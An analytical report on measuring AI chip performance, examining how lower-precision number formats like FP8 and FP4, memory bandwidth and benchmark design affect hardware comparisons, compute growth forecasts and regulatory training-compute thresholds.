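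Within that limit, companies may round the model to fewer bits, using a fixed set of sample data to choose the scales. They may not set weights to zero or retrain the model to recover lost accuracy. Setting weights to zero is the usual way to reach the H100's sparse rates, so its dense rates are the right comparison for the results.

NVIDIA first submitted benchmark results for the B200 in August 2024. With no limit on response time, one chip running the language model Llama 2 70B in FP4 produced 11,264 tokens per second, 3.7 times as many as an H100 running it in FP8. The table compares that result with the gains in specified speed, using NVIDIA's figure of 9,000 trillion FP4 operations per second for a B200 on an eight-chip board.

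| Measure | B200 compared with H100 |
|---|---|
| Peak rate, FP8 on both chips | 2.3 |
| Total processing performance | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 |
| Tokens per second, Llama 2 70B | 3.7 |
| Peak rate, FP4 compared with FP8 | 4.5 |

On this task, the switch to FP4 delivered most of its advertised gain, which total processing performance understates by more than a third. In the November 2024 training round, the B200 trained a GPT-3 model about twice as fast as the H100, a little less than the 2.3-fold gain in FP8. Measured by finished work, one generation of chips therefore improved by a factor of 3.7 on the first task and about 2 in training.

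The FP4 result also depends on MLPerf's accuracy threshold. A 4-bit version counts in full if it reaches 99% of the original model's score and doesn't count at all otherwise, though users may care about the difference between 99% and 100%.

### Peak rates and memory

The B200's memory bandwidth grew about as much as its FP8 rate, and for many tasks it matters more. A roofline calculation estimates which of the two holds a program back. It works out how long the arithmetic would take at the peak rate and how long the data would take to arrive, and assumes that the two overlap, so the slower one sets the pace:

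time = max(operations ÷ peak rate, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The rack can perform 720 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, and its memory delivers 576 trillion bytes per second. To run at full speed, the rack has to perform 1,250 operations for each byte its memory delivers, compared with 139 for the V100 from 2017.

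Shorter numbers offset much of that rise. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so the V100 had to perform 278 operations on each number it fetched. A 4-bit number takes up half a byte, so the GB200 has to perform 625. That is a 2.2-fold increase per number, compared with a ninefold increase per byte.

Chips answer a request in two stages. They first process all the tokens in the user's text together, then generate the answer one token at a time. In Epoch AI's example, each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For 100 users, the first stage takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and less than 1 millisecond of memory traffic, so the peak arithmetic rate determines the speed of this stage.

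Writing is the opposite, because the chips have to fetch the whole model again for every new token, since different users' tokens need different parts of it. They also have to fetch the stored attention results for each user's earlier text, about 278 million bytes per user. The arithmetic for 1,000 tokens takes 30 milliseconds at the peak rate. The table shows how long the memory transfers take if the developer stores the weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits and keeps the attention results in FP8.

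| Weights | Size of model, billion bytes | Fetching weights, ms | Fetching attention results, ms | Total, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,000 | 3,472 | 48 | 3,520 |
| 8-bit | 1,000 | 1,736 | 48 | 1,784 |
| 4-bit | 500 | 868 | 48 | 916 |

Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights makes text generation 3.8 times as fast, and none of that gain comes from faster arithmetic. A chip with no FP4 circuits would gain just as much if it could unpack the weights quickly enough. Even with 4-bit weights, the arithmetic units would be busy only about 3% of the time.

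The same calculation shows what a buyer gets from the 50% higher FP4 rate of the GB300. A GB300 rack has the same memory bandwidth as a GB200 rack, so the model writes no faster for these 100 users. Reading speeds up by about 30%, because attention runs in FP8, whose rate did not change. (This assumes that the model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token.)

Operators can use the idle arithmetic units by serving more users at once, so that each fetch of the weights produces more tokens, and by reading new requests while the memory is busy with old answers. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack that does both becomes limited by arithmetic at about 870 users. Its article gives the arithmetic time for writing answers as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in another, and the lower value would put that limit closer to 1,090 users. With requests of 25,000 tokens, attention takes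 much more arithmetic, and Epoch AI puts the limit at only 130 users.

Real systems don't reach their peak arithmetic rate or peak memory bandwidth. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that it fitted best if chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it accounts for the time chips spend sending data to one another. For the 100 users above, these corrections raise the writing time from 0.9 seconds to about 8. Five of those seconds come from the per-token delay, which a higher peak rate or more memory bandwidth would not reduce.

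### Capacity for AI agents

Counting chips by their 8-bit rate misses much of what makes one chip better than another at running models. The H200, for example, has the same logic die as the H100 but more and faster memory, according to IFP, a US think tank. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 trillion bytes per second, against 3.35 trillion for the H100. The H200 could therefore be 43% faster on tasks limited by memory bandwidth, but it counts as one H100-equivalent.

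In November 2026, Epoch AI published an alternative to counting operations, the Inference Performance Index. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain that inference performance can improve much more than raw operations per second.

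Combining the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data gives an estimate of the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that use a model to work through a long task in many steps. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, counted all chips sold to date and found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, a doubling time of 5.5 months. Capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold (Epoch AI, *AI chips*), a doubling time of 8.7 months.

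Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.8, so the average 8-bit operation per second in the world's stock of chips became 1.8 times as useful for running agents within a year. That change accounts for 37% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Li attributes the faster growth largely to newer chips and expects it to slow. The effect should fade once the newest designs make up most of the stock, unless their successors bring an equally large jump.

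Both growth rates use estimated sales. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for most of its sales figures span about a factor of two, though an error that affects both years equally would cancel out of the growth rate. The difference between the two growth rates is more reliable than either rate alone, because both use the same sales estimates. It depends instead on how well the index ranks the chips.

An index built from specifications may also rank unusual designs badly. Most AI chips keep a model's weights in separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory, but Groq's chips keep them in memory on the chip itself. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that such a chip has no high-bandwidth memory, yet moves data at 150 trillion bytes per second, compared with 8 trillion for a B200. A measure based only on high-bandwidth memory would score it zero, an error that timing the chip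 on a task would avoid.

### Speed targets

The AA-AgentPerf benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, replays the recorded work of coding agents to measure how many a system can run at once while still answering each one fast enough. Its main result is the number of agents per megawatt of power. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports a 20-fold gain over the H100's generation. The GB300's specified peak rate at FP4 is 7.6 times the H100's at FP8, but only 3.8 times as high per watt.

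Speed targets can produce gains that large from modest improvements in hardware. Suppose a system needs 20 milliseconds to fetch a model's weights for each token, plus 0.1 milliseconds per agent, and each agent must get a token every 25 milliseconds. The system can run 50 agents. A system twice as fast in both respects needs 10 milliseconds plus 0.05 per agent and can run 300, so doubling the speed multiplies the score by six. If the target were 100 milliseconds, the systems would run 800 and 1,800 agents, a gain by a factor of only 2.25.

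Both answers are correct. Someone who needs fast agents can run six times as many. But the growth rate depends on the speed target as much as on the chip, so a tester who tightens the target between two rounds can change the trend even if the hardware stays the same. Publishing results at several speeds would show how much of a gain depends on the target.

### Changing software and changing tasks

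Timed results also combine the effects of hardware and software. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), which announces SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, describes hardware as improving in yearly steps and software as improving every day. Speculative decoding, for example, is a software technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once, so the chips fetch the large model's weights less often. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2 on the same chips.

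If a tester ran the H100 in 2023 and the B300 in 2026, each with the software of its day, the comparison would count three years of software improvements as hardware gains. Testers can reduce this error by rerunning the old chip with current software. SemiAnalysis continually retests several generations of chips for its benchmark, now named InferenceX. But engineers put most of their effort into the newest chips, and some techniques work only on them, so retesting can't completely separate hardware gains from software gains.

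Companies can also tune software for a benchmark. SemiAnalysis complains in *About InferenceX* that participants in other benchmarks often submit software written specially for the test, so buyers learn little about ordinary use. SemiAnalysis has a competing product to promote, but the problem is an old one in computing. Peak rates at least avoid it, since they don't depend on who wrote the program.

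A test task that never changes eventually stops resembling what people use the machines for. Artificial Analysis objects that most hardware tests use artificial requests of fixed length and disable techniques that real services depend on. Coding agents, for instance, repeatedly send the same long text with a little added each time. SemiAnalysis explains that a service can save the attention results for the repeated part, so its speed depends on how well it stores them and moves them between machines. This ability doesn't affect the results of tests that use single requests of fixed length.

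Replacing a benchmark's task keeps the benchmark relevant, but the old and new results are no longer directly comparable. Chain-linking can connect them if testers run at least one system on both tasks, though the link may depend on which system they use, since a chip with fast memory may do much better on the new task than on the old one.

HPL avoids the problem because its task has never changed, and with 67 lists it is the only long series of this kind. But it measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers hardly use. InferenceX began only in October 2025, and the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents covers a single year in which buyers were moving to a new generation of chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI had used its roofline model of Kimi K2.6 to project that the world's inference capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year. The two estimates differ in method, workload and period, and the history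 is too short to tell how much of the difference is a real acceleration.

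## What precision gains do to long-range forecasts

Most forecasts of computing power extrapolate a past growth rate. If a change of number format contributed to that growth, the forecast assumes, usually implicitly, that another change of the same size will follow.

### How one step inflates a growth rate

Suppose throughput in any single format grows steadily, so that its natural logarithm rises by *g* each year. At some point in a window of *D* years, the analyst's figures switch to a faster format, which multiplies throughput by *J*. Comparing the first figure with the last gives

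apparent rate = *g* + ln(*J*) / *D*

Epoch AI's trend for throughput in 16-bit arithmetic is 36% growth a year. If a switch to lower precision adds a one-off 8-fold speed-up during a ten-year window, the apparent growth rate over that window rises to 67% a year. In natural logarithms, the trend contributes 0.307 a year and the speed-up contributes 2.079 spread over ten years, or 0.208 a year, for a total of 0.515. Extending the 67% rate for another ten years multiplies throughput by 173, compared with 22 at the 36% rate.

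The first forecast is 8 times the second because it includes a second step as large as the first. Over *H* years the forecast is too high by a factor of *J*^(*H*/*D*), which here is 2.8 after five years and 64 after twenty. The apparent growth rate also depends on the length of the data window. The same step gives a rate of 106% if the data cover five years and 51% if they cover twenty.

Fitting a line through many chips can make the error worse. If the chips are evenly spread in time and the step comes a fraction *p* of the way through the window, the fitted slope is

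*g* + 6*p*(1 − *p*) × ln(*J*) / *D*

If the step comes halfway through the window, the extra term in the fitted line's slope is 1.5 times as large as in the end-point comparison. The apparent growth rate becomes 86% a year, which compounds to a factor of 490 over ten years. The fitted line is more accurate than the end-point comparison only if the step falls roughly in the first or last fifth of the window.

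A past gain from moving to lower precision belongs in a forecast's starting level but not in its growth rate. Someone forecasting 16-bit matrix throughput from an H100 should start at 989 trillion operations per second, not at the chip's FP32 rate of 67 trillion. Starting from the FP32 figure would make the forecast about 15 times too low even if the growth rate were right.

### Few steps left, or more to come

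Del Sozzo and colleagues argue against extrapolating gains from moves to lower precision. They criticize the version of Huang's law that NVIDIA presented at the Computex trade show in 2024. It compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion FP16 operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion sparse FP4 operations per second. They put the growth rate between the two chips at 138% a year, 65 percentage points above the fastest rate they found within any one format.

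The thousandfold gain includes three one-off improvements. Going from FP16 to FP4 accounts for a factor of 4 on the B200, and sparsity for a factor of 2. Matrix units account for a factor of about 7.4, based on the H100. Dividing by all three leaves a factor of 18 in eight years, or 43% a year. Repeating the precision gain over the next eight years would require chips to go from 4 bits to 1.

Only two halvings remain after 4 bits: to 2 bits, which can represent four values, and to 1 bit, which can represent two. If each halving doubled the peak rate, together they would give a factor of 4, equal to four and a half years of growth at 36% a year. That estimate is optimistic because other parts of the calculation don't shrink in proportion. With NVFP4's shared scales, going from 4 bits to 1 would cut storage only from 4.5 bits to 1.5, a factor of 3. A running total of 12,288 products would shrink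 only from 21 bits to 15. It is also unclear whether developers would want the shorter formats, since *QuEST* found 4 bits slightly better than 3 for a given amount of compute. For cuts much below 4 bits, the arithmetic therefore supports Del Sozzo and colleagues.

The opposing view is that forecasts should count the speedups users received. A developer who moved from FP32 on general-purpose cores to FP8 on matrix units finished the same work sooner, and a forecast that omits this speedup is wrong about what matters to the developer. Hobbhahn came round to much the same view of the FP32 trend.

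One-off gains have also kept coming. Matrix units arrived in 2017, TF32 and structured sparsity in 2020, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024. NVIDIA then gained more speed without a new bit width, by giving less chip area to INT8 and FP64 on the B300 and by favouring FP8 over BF16 on Rubin. A forecaster in 2016 who allowed for FP16's bit width halving twice would have multiplied the forecast by 4 and missed the larger gain from matrix units.

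Both arguments can be right, because the limit on bits restricts only one kind of gain. The two sides disagree about whether other kinds of gains will continue at the pace of the past ten years. No law of hardware requires them to, and the examples above are too few and too different to yield a reliable rate.

### How earlier trends held up

Rubin, released about ten years after the P100 and four years after the H100, is a convenient test case. The table extends four trends to late 2026 and compares them with Rubin's dense rates, in trillions of operations per second.

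| Trend | Starting rate | Growth per year | Forecast | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, from the P100 | 11 | 28% | 147 | 130 |
| BF16 on matrix units, from the H100 | 989 | 36% | 3,380 | 4,000 |
| Fastest format, from the H100, at the 16-bit rate | 1,979 | 36% | 6,770 | 35,000 |
| Fastest format, from the H100, at the mixed rate | 1,979 | 103% | 33,400 | 35,000 |

The mixed rate in the last row comes from comparing the P100's FP16 rate in 2016 with the H100's FP8 rate in 2022. The algebra gives reason to distrust such a trend, yet its forecast came within 5% of Rubin's FP4 peak. The fixed-precision trends predicted their own formats well but the headline figure badly. The FP32 forecast was 13% too high for FP32, but Rubin's BF16 rate is 27 times as high as that forecast. The first three rows are an easier test than the last, because Epoch AI fitted the 28% and 36% rates to data that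 include chips from the forecast period.

The two trends compare more evenly when speed is measured on completed tasks. In the 2024 MLPerf tests, the B200 was about twice as fast as the H100 at training, which did not use the new number format. The 36% trend, which leaves out format changes, gives a factor of 1.9 for training, and the mixed trend gives 4.6. With a switch from FP8 to FP4, the B200 was 3.7 times as fast as the H100 at running Llama 2 70B. For that task, the 36% trend gives 1.8, about half the measured speedup, and the mixed trend gives 3.9.

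The best-known forecast in FP32 terms is Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu. It combines two models. The first relates a GPU's FP32 rate to its transistor size and number of cores, two features chosen from 21 candidates, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The second extends the past trends in both features until they hit a limit. In this model, transistors stop shrinking at around the width of a silicon atom, about 0.7 nanometres in the extreme case. After that, designers can still add cores by giving each core fewer transistors, down to roughly the lowest number seen so far, 600,000.

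Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran 1,000 simulations with different limits and trends. The median date was 2030 for transistors to stop shrinking and 2033 for GPUs to stop gaining cores. They concluded that progress in this kind of GPU would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 operations per second.

The forecast is holding up for the hardware it models, which excludes matrix units. Rubin's FP32 rate, 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is just above the bottom of the range, although Rubin has two dies and each alone would fall below it. With matrix units, the H100's BF16 rate was already near the top of the range in the year of the forecast, and Rubin's is four times the top. Anyone who read the range as a ceiling on AI computing was therefore misled from the start. Epoch AI also lists limitations unrelated to number format, such as leaving out chips built in stacked layers and assuming that transistors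 would keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years.

### A forecast in separate parts

The record suggests keeping both kinds of growth but putting them in separate terms, so that the one-off gains can run out:

gain after *t* years = (1 + *g*)^*t* × (*J* × *K*)^*S*(*t*)

Here *g* is annual growth at fixed precision, *J* is the total useful gain still to come from shorter formats, and *K* is the total from other one-off design changes. *S*(*t*) is the share of those gains, on a logarithmic scale, that programs have received by year *t*. It rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1.

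The forecast below starts from a program that runs in FP8 on Rubin in late 2026, and follows the throughput of one leading chip. *S* is one half in 2029 and 1 in 2032. This schedule is a little slower than the three to five years that Epoch AI found for earlier formats. For simplicity, the other one-off gains follow the same schedule.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-precision growth per year, *g* | 22% | 33% | 44% |
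| Shorter formats, *J* | 1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Other one-off gains, *K* | 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Total gain by late 2029 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Total gain by late 2032 | 3.3 | 11.6 | 78 |
| Average growth per year to 2032 | 22% | 51% | 107% |

The low, central and high growth rates are the bottom, middle and top of the 95% range for 16-bit matrix throughput in Epoch AI's data. The low case assumes that programs stay in 8 bits, which is optimal for large training runs under the scaling law of Kim and colleagues. The central case assumes a gain of 1.4 times from shorter formats. This lies between two estimates for the best recent 4-bit training methods on a chip that runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8. They would gain 1.2 times on a whole program that does much of its work in BF16, and 1.8 times on matrix products alone. The high case assumes a full doubling from FP4 and another from a 2-bit format, both without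 loss of quality.

Other one-off gains are the hardest to estimate. The high value, 2.2, is the ratio of FP8's speedup to BF16's between the H100 and Rubin. The central value is about the square root of that, and the low case assumes no such gain.

In the central case, ordinary growth accounts for 70% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Performance in the fastest dense format grew 105% a year from the H100 to Rubin, and extending that rate would give a 74-fold increase by 2032. That is possible but a poor central estimate, because it is close to the high case, which needs three favourable assumptions to hold at once, including a useful 2-bit format.

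Forecasting precision gains as a separate term helps more over longer horizons. After 2032, the central forecast returns to growth of 33% a year, or a factor of 17 over the following decade. Continuing at the 51% average would give a factor of 60 and repeat the error that the separate term is meant to avoid.

Growth at fixed precision is also uncertain. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected transistors to stop shrinking in 2030. If throughput grows at 22% a year until then and stops, the low case ends at a 2.2-fold gain instead of 3.3-fold. Power may limit growth sooner. BF16 throughput per watt has recently grown by 12% a year, on the higher estimate. For a buyer who can't get more electricity, using that rate instead of 33% cuts the central forecast for 2032 from an 11.6-fold gain to about 4-fold.

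### Cotra's assumptions and a question without a format

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as *Biological Anchors*, forecasts when someone could afford to train a transformative AI model. One of its inputs is the number of operations a dollar buys. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts by Lennart Heim, Cotra assumed this number would double every 2.5 years and level off after growing a millionfold.

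Heim's summary also breaks down how hardware could improve by a factor of about 144 in 20 years. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, and chip designs specialized for deep learning, including low precision and faster links between chips, contribute a factor of 6. Lower sale prices, economies of scale and spreading research costs over longer product lives each contribute a factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale, the specialized designs account for 36% of the total gain. Without them, the gain would be 24-fold, a doubling every 4.4 years.

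Cotra's forecast correctly treats low precision as part of a bounded gain, but its allowance of a factor of 6 over twenty years may have been too small. Rubin's FP4 peak is 8.75 times its BF16 peak, so on paper, hardware exceeded that allowance in six years. Users have seen far less of that gain in training.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra's forecast was close on operations per dollar but far too low on algorithmic progress, meaning the fall in the computation needed for a given result. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, while the retrospective uses an estimate of 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65. Counting an eightfold format gain twice would be a much smaller error, so number format does not explain why the forecast was wrong.

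Some forecasts don't specify a number format. A forecasting tournament on existential risk asked for the lowest price of one GFLOPS (a billion floating-point operations per second) on "a widely-used processor" in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the question as worded in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* names no format. At $26,000, an H100 provides a GFLOPS for 39 cents in FP32, 2.6 cents in BF16 and 1.3 cents in FP8. Two forecasters who agreed completely about hardware but assumed different formats could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of 30, equivalent to 12 years of progress at Cotra's rate.

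### Supercomputers and total capacity

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered data on 500 systems and measured growth among those that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. From 2019 to early 2025, performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

The forecasters chose 16-bit rates over those of the fastest available format. The faster rates would have made systems from the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice, because few developers were then training in 8 bits. Using them would also have built a continuing shift to shorter formats into the forecast, and the forecasters did not want to make any claim about that shift. They acknowledge that a 16-bit series leaves out gains that AI companies really made.

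An appendix also gives the trends for 8-bit formats and for the fastest of the 32-, 16- and 8-bit rates. Pilz and colleagues forecast from the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. The table applies each set of growth rates to that system for five years.

| Rates used | Growth in performance | Growth per chip | Chips in 2030 | Hardware cost | Power |
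|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.54 | 1.60 | 2.1 million | $180 billion | 8.5 GW |
| 8-bit (from mid-2021) | 2.60 | 1.54 | 2.8 million | $220 billion | 13 GW |
| Fastest format | 2.55 | 1.77 | 1.3 million | $120 billion | 5.4 GW |

Total performance grows at almost the same rate in every row, which is why Pilz and colleagues describe the trends as mostly consistent. But the rows differ in how much of that growth comes from better chips and how much from more chips, and this changes the forecast of how much power the leading system will need. Using the rates for the fastest format would reduce the published forecast of 9 gigawatts to little more than half that amount.

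The formula for one-off steps explains the gap between 1.77 and 1.60. Over the six years of data, the difference compounds to a factor of about 1.9, close to one doubling. In 2019 the leading systems mostly used V100s, whose fastest matrix format was FP16. By 2025 they used H100s, which run 8-bit formats at twice the 16-bit rate. A forecast that uses the higher rate therefore assumes that lower precision will provide nearly another doubling by 2030. FP4 could provide one in theory. However, the ranges around the power and cost trends overlap, and the three rows cover slightly different systems and periods, so some of the spread is noise.

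A newer estimate, from October 2026, covers all AI chips, not only the largest systems. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when sales of the H100 took off. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity of the largest single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

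These estimates use 8-bit rates, so the choice of format will matter more once they include Rubin. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

Suppose a maker sells only B300s in one year and equal numbers of B300s and Rubins in the next, with total unit sales unchanged. The computing capacity it sells grows by 125% when measured in 8-bit operations and by 30% in BF16. If growth in the 8-bit series speeds up in 2027, readers will also need the 16-bit series to tell whether the chip industry is expanding faster or NVIDIA has only raised FP8 performance more than 16-bit performance.

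AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, has the same ambiguity, although it separates chip efficiency from production. It forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027, with chip efficiency contributing 1.35-fold a year and production 1.65-fold. It measures efficiency as performance density, or TPP per unit of die area, so larger packages don't raise it.

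The forecast puts the average chip of 2025 at 1.22 times the H100's performance density. Two more years of growth at 1.35 times a year bring that to 2.2 times in 2027. Rubin has two dies, each about as large as the H100's, so dividing its performance by their combined area gives about 2.0 times the H100's density in BF16 and 4.4 times in FP8. The forecast of 2.2 will therefore look accurate in BF16 but far too low in FP8, even before allowing for the older chips that will still be on sale.

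### Counting a gain twice

Forecasts of AI progress often multiply hardware growth by algorithmic progress to get "effective compute". The gain from a lower-precision format can reasonably be counted in either factor, because the format lets a chip do more operations per second but also requires new software and training methods. Counting the same gain in both factors is a mistake because it overstates the growth in effective compute.

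Whether gains from lower precision count as algorithmic progress depends on how the analyst measures that progress. One method counts the operations needed to reach a set level of performance. Switching from BF16 to FP8 barely changes that count, so the gain doesn't count as algorithmic progress. Another method starts from the cost of reaching that level and divides out the fall in hardware prices. If the analyst tracks those prices for only one number format, any saving from shorter numbers will look like better algorithms.

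Suppose that over some period hardware improves by a factor of 1.36 at fixed precision, a new format doubles speed without loss, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations to a third. The true reduction in cost is 1.36 × 2 × 3, or about 8.2-fold. The table shows the total an analyst gets from each combination of methods.

| Hardware trend | Algorithms measured by operations (3) | Algorithms measured by cost, after dividing by 1.36 (6) |
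|---|---|---|
| Fixed precision (1.36) | 4.1, format gain missing | 8.2, correct |
| Fastest format (2.72) | 8.2, correct | 16.3, format gain counted twice |

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) apply the cost method to running models. They collected current and past prices for reaching given benchmark scores, restricted the data to open models, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. They estimate algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. Serving a model in fewer bits lowers its price, so that estimate can include gains from lower precision. If operators gained a full doubling from shorter formats over three years and the hardware trend left it out, the doubling would contribute 26% a year, and progress from other sources would be 2.4-fold a year instead of threefold. An analyst could still use the threefold figure, but only alongside hardware growth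 measured at a fixed precision.

The same caution applies when different methods seem to confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists that estimate beside two others. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guesses about fourfold a year. The rates are close, but they may not measure the same thing. The first of the three estimates includes format gains in running models if the hardware trend omits them, while an estimate based on training operations largely excludes format gains.

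Cotra's forecast avoids counting gains from lower precision twice. It treats them as hardware progress, and its main source on algorithmic progress measures the number of operations needed to match an older image classifier, which doesn't fall just because each operation uses lower precision.

### Training totals and legal thresholds

Training compute has its own unit problem. Researchers usually state it as a number of operations, about six per parameter per token, whatever the format. When a developer doesn't publish the size of the model and its data, outsiders estimate the total from the hardware:

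operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × share of peak achieved

A chip's peak rate depends on the number format, which many developers no longer disclose. A training run on 2,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of peak would total 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations at the BF16 rate and 1.4 × 10²⁵ at the FP8 rate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so this model would exceed the threshold only under the FP8 estimate.

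The higher figure is probably too high even for a run in FP8, because programs rarely reach the same share of peak speed when the peak doubles. With the 1.36-fold speed-up that Luo and colleagues measured, the total would be 9.3 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Making an estimate from hardware requires knowing the number format and the utilization measured in that format.

Precision also affects forecasts. Epoch AI has estimated that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for training in 2030, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations. Each H100-equivalent would perform 9 × 10²¹ operations, which takes 105 days at the H100's full BF16 rate and 53 days at its full FP8 rate. Real runs would take longer, but at these full rates, switching from BF16 to FP8 would let the same chips perform about twice as many operations in the same time.

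California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The law does not weight operations by bit width, so a developer who moves to a shorter format can exceed the threshold with fewer chips or in less time. As formats shrink, the same threshold therefore covers less expensive training runs.

Weighting training operations by bits, as TPP does for chips, would create a worse problem. Moving a training run from FP8 to FP4 would halve its weighted total, although by the exchange rates from NVIDIA's experiments the operations keep 63% to 88% of their value. Developers could train more capable models under the same limit just by changing format. A plain count treats FP4 and FP8 operations as equal, which is also inexact but closer to the truth in most of that range. Regulators therefore have good reason to weight by bits when limiting chips but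 not when limiting training runs.

A twofold error shifts forecast dates less for training runs than for chips, because training compute grows faster. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, mistaking BF16 for FP8 moves the date at which models cross a compute threshold by about five months. If chip throughput grows 36% a year, the same twofold error moves the forecast date by more than two years.
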